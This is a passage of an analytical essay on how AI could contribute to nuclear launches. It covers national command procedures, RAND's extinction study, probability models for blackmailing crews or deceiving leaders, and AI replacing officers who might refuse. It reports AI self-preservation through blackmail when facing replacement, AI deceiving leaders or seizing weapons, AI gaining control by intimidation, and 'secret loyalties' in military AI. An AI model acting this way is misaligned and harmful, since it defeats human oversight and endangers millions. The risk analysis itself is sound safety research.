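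### North Korea, France and Israel

The evidence is weakest for North Korea. A 2013 law allowed only the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un, to give the final order. A September 2022 law keeps the decision with him but adds that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance.

The law does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. North Korea published it partly to deter anyone from trying to kill Kim, so the law may exaggerate what the forces can do. Lewis and Tertrais had already suggested in 2019 that the country might have a procedure for retaliating by default unless someone countermanded the strike. They also found that the other eight nuclear-armed states claimed to require two people at some stage, but they found no such claim from North Korea.

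In France, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a second code. A separate "security chain", which usually includes a special unit of gendarmes, checks that the order is genuine and that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. Anyone who corrupted the military chain would also have to get past the security chain, whose members answer to different superiors. France keeps secret its emergency arrangements for replacing a president who dies.

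Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The most specific account of its launch procedure is from 1991, when Seymour Hersh wrote that a launch needed three keys from top civilian and military leaders. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether this was correct or is still the practice.

### More power in fewer hands

A government that wants to retaliate after its leaders are dead has to let someone else act. Britain does this by letter, Russia does it through its Perimeter system, and North Korea does it by law, at least on paper. Each arrangement could leave a launch to a few people far from the capital, acting on their own understanding of events. They would need to know whether their government still existed, which they could not learn from an authentication code.

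From 1957 to 1968, some American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the President. The head of NORAD kept a narrower authority to use low-yield defensive weapons until 1992.

These arrangements also make it easier for leaders to wait out an uncertain warning. Britain can keep its missiles at several days' notice partly because an enemy would struggle to find the submarine. Its system therefore relies heavily on the crew's judgement but puts much less time pressure on a Prime Minister who might be looking at a deepfake. Lewis and Tertrais similarly argue that most states face so little risk of a disarming surprise attack that their leaders could take time to deliberate.

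Defenders of systems without external locks say that discipline and careful selection make up for the lack of locks. The British government argued in 2007 that coded locks are not relevant on a submarine because so many people must act together to launch. This argument is more convincing when one officer is blackmailed than when the whole crew believes a deception.

Good officers may also question an order that makes no sense. Lewis and Tertrais cite an American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a reason before launching in peacetime. But he was only predicting his own behaviour, and no state publishes test results that would show how typical he is.

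Storing warheads apart from their missiles is a more reliable safeguard because it does not depend on what anyone believes. But it is hardly possible on a submarine, since the crew cannot return to port for its warheads. If China and India keep more warheads at sea or on missiles in silos, they will need something else to stop a crew that wants to launch, and neither has said publicly what that would be.

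## What an attempt would need in order to succeed

Somebody would need a reason to want the weapons launched, whichever country they belonged to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat means the intentions and abilities of whoever might do harm. Because the terms are multiplied, a weak chain of command poses little danger if nobody wants to exploit it.

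### Who would want a launch

Experts worry about two broad paths to an AI catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People could use AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. In the nuclear case, a government might also try to set two of its rivals against each other.

A misaligned AI would usually have good reason to avoid nuclear war. Whatever its long-term goals, it would probably need to keep running to achieve them. It would depend on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to maintain them, and a large nuclear war would put all of these at risk.

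Some aims could override an AI's interest in preserving the people, power and data centres it depends on. An AI that cared only about finishing a task today would lose nothing if the power failed tomorrow. One that expected its developers to shut it down might also conclude that it had little to lose, and several models in Anthropic's blackmail study made threats when they faced replacement. Another might want people dead and have machines that could run without them, or might wrongly expect a single strike to stay limited. The models in Payne's war games used nuclear weapons readily, but the simulated strikes did not threaten the data centres they ran on. There is no public evidence that any AI system has tried to cause a real launch.

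A person using AI may not care what happens to data centres. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) raises the possibility that terrorists would deliberately try to start a war between the United States and Russia. An extortionist, by contrast, would want governments to believe a launch was possible but would gain nothing from an actual one.

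*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) uses the term "catalytic escalation" for a nuclear war that a third party sets off between two other countries. A government that tried this would risk discovery and retaliation, and its own people might suffer from the fallout. A government already fighting a nuclear power would usually prefer the enemy's crews not to fire at all.

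AI could give governments a different motive for nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence work could make an opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find, and so make destroying them first seem less risky. A government that wanted to do this would order its own forces to strike and would not need to trick another country's. But knowing that their weapons had become easier to find could make its rivals more likely to believe a false warning of an attack.

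The actors most able to make such an attempt seem to have the least motive. Governments have the best intelligence services but also the most to lose from a nuclear war, while people with nothing to lose rarely have access to anyone in a nuclear chain of command. Advanced AI matters partly because it could give such people some of a government's abilities.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. The study left aside whether AI would try. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat,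 and then tried to disprove it.

Nuclear war seemed the least able of the three to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that even if AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the "nuclear winter" caused by soot from the fires. People live in too many places to target directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

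The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes RAND's report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately bring AI into its decisions, AI could take control of weapons without permission, or AI could deceive people into using them. RAND calls deception "soft" when it uses messages to persuade leaders that a strike is necessary, and "hard" when it manipulates technical data or signals.

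RAND concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction by any method. It would need much less to bring about a single launch through blackmail or deception.

| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | Needed for one launch through blackmail or deception |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Any aim that a launch would serve, whether the AI's or its user's |
| Control over key physical systems | None, if people with access carry out the launch |
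| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | None |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | The same ability, but only until the launch |

A nuclear strike could also do great harm without causing extinction. Maas and colleagues point out that one modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. They cite an estimate that a war using 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates.

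The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. After German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

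One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and was not trying to offer comfort about the horrors of nuclear war. That defence is fair, but it also means the finding on extinction is no reassurance about a single launch. The Observatory points out that the report does treat "deception and disinformation used to influence key individuals with authority to use nuclear weapons" as a serious risk. That wording fits leaders much better than launch crews.

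The Rotterdam example also bears on motive. If an AI could gain control by frightening people, it would have little use for an all-out war that destroyed its own power supply. A single strike, or a believable threat of one, might serve it better.

### Six pathways from AI to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and nuclear weapons and described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely.

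| Pathway | How it could contribute to a war |
|---|---|
| AI in nuclear decisions | A military lets AI authorise launches or choose targets with too little supervision |
| Pressure on human decisions | Faster fighting, or fear of what an enemy's AI can do, leaves people less time to think |
| AI in surrounding systems | Trouble in electricity grids or intelligence computers affects the nuclear forces that depend on them |
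| Damage to the information environment | Disinformation distorts the evidence that leaders rely on |
| Cyberattacks on NC3 | AI helps attackers disrupt command systems, and the victim may mistake the attack for the start of a war |
| Wider effects on nuclear stability | AI helps one side track another's submarines, so a first strike looks more attractive |

None of the six involves blackmailing a launch crew. Specialists may have left it out because they consider crews well protected, or because they have thought more about machines than about the people who operate them. Of the six, damage to information comes closest to deceiving leaders.

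Kinds of escalation also differ in what the people involved intend. A President who retaliated against an imaginary attack would be escalating inadvertently because of false information, although whoever planted it would have acted on purpose. If a blackmailed crew managed to fire, the country under attack would not know that the launch was unauthorised and might respond as if the President had ordered it.

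### How the odds multiply

A simple model shows why it matters how many people an attacker needs. Suppose *k* people must cooperate, each would comply with a blackmailer with probability *c*, and each would report the threat with probability *r*. If all of these are independent, the chance that everyone complies and nobody reports is

(*c*(1 − *r*))ᵏ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5. Each person then goes along in silence with probability 0.05. The chance that two people both do so is 0.0025, or one in 400. A Minuteman launch normally involves two crews, with four officers in total, and the chance that all four go along in silence is about 0.000006, or one in 160,000. If the military raised the reporting rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance for four people would fall by a factor of 625.

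The attacker would also need the enabling codes. If the chance of having them were one in a million, the result for four people would drop to about six in a trillion. The attacker could also try to blackmail the people who handle the codes, but this would increase *k*. A British submarine carries everything it needs to launch, so the calculation has no term for codes and the protection depends mainly on *k*, *c* and *r*.

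These numbers are so small only because they assume the officers act independently, an assumption Sagan questions in his work on redundancy. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that some shared condition, such as a threat to everyone's families or a habit of covering for colleagues, leads all four officers to comply and none to report. The overall chance before considering the codes is then about one in 100, some 1,600 times higher than if the officers acted independently, and adding a fifth and sixth officer would hardly change it.

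Deception creates this kind of common-cause failure by design. If the whole crew receives the same false order and believes it, nobody has anything to report, and *k* no longer helps. Crews train to carry out any order that passes its authentication checks, so preventing a launch depends almost entirely on those checks, and the chance of a launch is close to the chance that a false order passes them.

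A forger could guess a valid code or get one from somebody with access. If the chance of guessing correctly were one in a million and the chance of somebody supplying a code were one in 10,000, the total chance would be about one in 10,000, and stronger codes would barely reduce it.

Misleading a President involves different steps. False evidence of an attack must seem credible enough to reach the President (*f*), nobody must correct it in time (*u*), the President must order a strike (*d*), and the forces must carry out the order (*e*). The chance of a launch is *f* × *u* × *d* × *e*. With invented values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9, it is about one in 7,400. In a crisis, officers might have less time to find the error, and the President might be more willing to believe the false evidence. If *u* rose to 0.2 and *d* to 0.6, the chance would be about one in 930, or eight times as high.

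| Term | What evidence there is | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, false evidence reaches the President | No public record of a deliberate attempt | No |
| *u*, nobody corrects it in time | Officers caught the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but nobody was working against them | Roughly, for accidents; not for deliberate fakes |
| *d*, the President orders a strike | Two-thirds of participants launched in Weiner and Kütt's simulation, but no American President is known to have faced the choice | No |
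| *e*, the forces carry out the order | Exercises and tests, with classified results | The military probably can, but outsiders cannot |

Estimating a yearly risk from any of this would also require knowing how often people or AI systems would try, which depends on motive. The only term anyone can measure well is *e*, the reliability of the forces. The military works to keep it close to one, which makes the danger worse.

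### Estimates of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of a related danger, an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* explains that such a war begins when one country mistakes something like an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack or a provocation.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where several things must all go wrong, their probabilities multiply, and where any one of several events would be enough, their rates add up. In the main branch of one fault tree for a nuclear launch, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to take it seriously enough to bring in the President, and the President has to decide to launch.

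They used American figures from 1977 to 1983 for the false alarms. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 conferences to look into a possible missile launch, and either none or two at the next level of seriousness. They put the most likely chance of a crisis between the two countries at 2% a year, counting only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years.

In the preprint of the article, which differs from the published version, the mean estimate is 2% a year and the median is 0.9%. 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a false warning in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

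The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch because of a false alarm, since none ever has. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. If leaders have faced such a decision *n* times and never launched, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2). The researchers knew of only one such occasion, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average of one in three. That figure reflects the lack of data much more than how leaders behave.

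There are few ways to check the result. Going 37 years without an inadvertent war lets us reject, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 8%. Barrett and colleagues also compared their median with an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the chance that deterrence would fail for any reason at around 1% a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the likelihood of a crisis from Hellman. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values.

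Their model does not cover unauthorised launches, so it cannot help estimate the risk from a blackmailed crew. It is more relevant to the risk from a misled leader, but it assumes that false alarms coincide with crises only by chance. The researchers acknowledge that terrorists might time their actions to coincide with a crisis. Anyone using AI to deceive a government might do the same.

If leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the yearly risk in the model is roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis. Someone who used disinformation to double that chance would therefore roughly double the risk of war. Barrett and colleagues also quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD used to judge warnings. By his account, NORAD gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions about as much weight as satellites or radars, and any two of the three could justify high confidence that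 an attack was under way. Alarming political intelligence could therefore have taken the place of a second sensor.

The model is probably most useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could trust the other to do so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to discover that a warning was false. If both took their forces off high alert half the time, it would fall to about 0.5%. Both measures should also help against deliberately faked warnings, though the model cannot measure how much.

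### Replacing the people who might refuse

The terms *c* and *r* describe people who can refuse an order and report it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. Launching the torpedo normally required the consent of the captain and the political officer, but on this submarine a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, also had to agree, and he refused. The paper's claim that any other submarine there would have fired is too confident, because the story relies heavily on crew members' recollections from years later. Still, the story shows how one more person with the power to refuse could matter.

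AI could remove such people from the chain of command. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group might seize power with AI far more capable than the systems of its time. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people's reluctance to act illegally has limited what rulers can do. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer face that limit. Forethought also warns of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it.

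Forethought's argument about coups also applies to nuclear forces. An AI system in place of a launch officer would have no debts, affairs or children for a blackmailer to exploit. However, copies of one model would share the same flaws, so they would count as one person in the formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of a hidden loyalty that would make it launch without an order. Each copy would then be 500 times less likely to fail than an officer in the earlier example, who went along in silence with probability 0.05. But four copies would all fail together with a probability of one in 10,000, compared with one in 160,000 for four independent officers.

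Maas and colleagues found few states interested in fully automating nuclear command, and American law and policy keep people involved in the decision and the launch. Automation seems more likely to spread first to supporting jobs, such as comparing warnings or investigating reports of suspicious behaviour. Software could then replace most of the people who might notice that something was wrong, even if a crew still turned the keys by hand.

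Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and have outsiders check it for secret loyalties. Using different suppliers would restore some independence, though models with similar training might still fail to detect the same fake.

It also calls for AI systems to follow the law even when a leader tells them otherwise, but predicts that militaries will be reluctant to let machines judge which orders are legal. That reluctance would be especially strong in nuclear forces. An AI that could refuse an unlawful order might also wrongly refuse a lawful one, and an enemy who knew this might try to convince it that a real order to retaliate was illegal.
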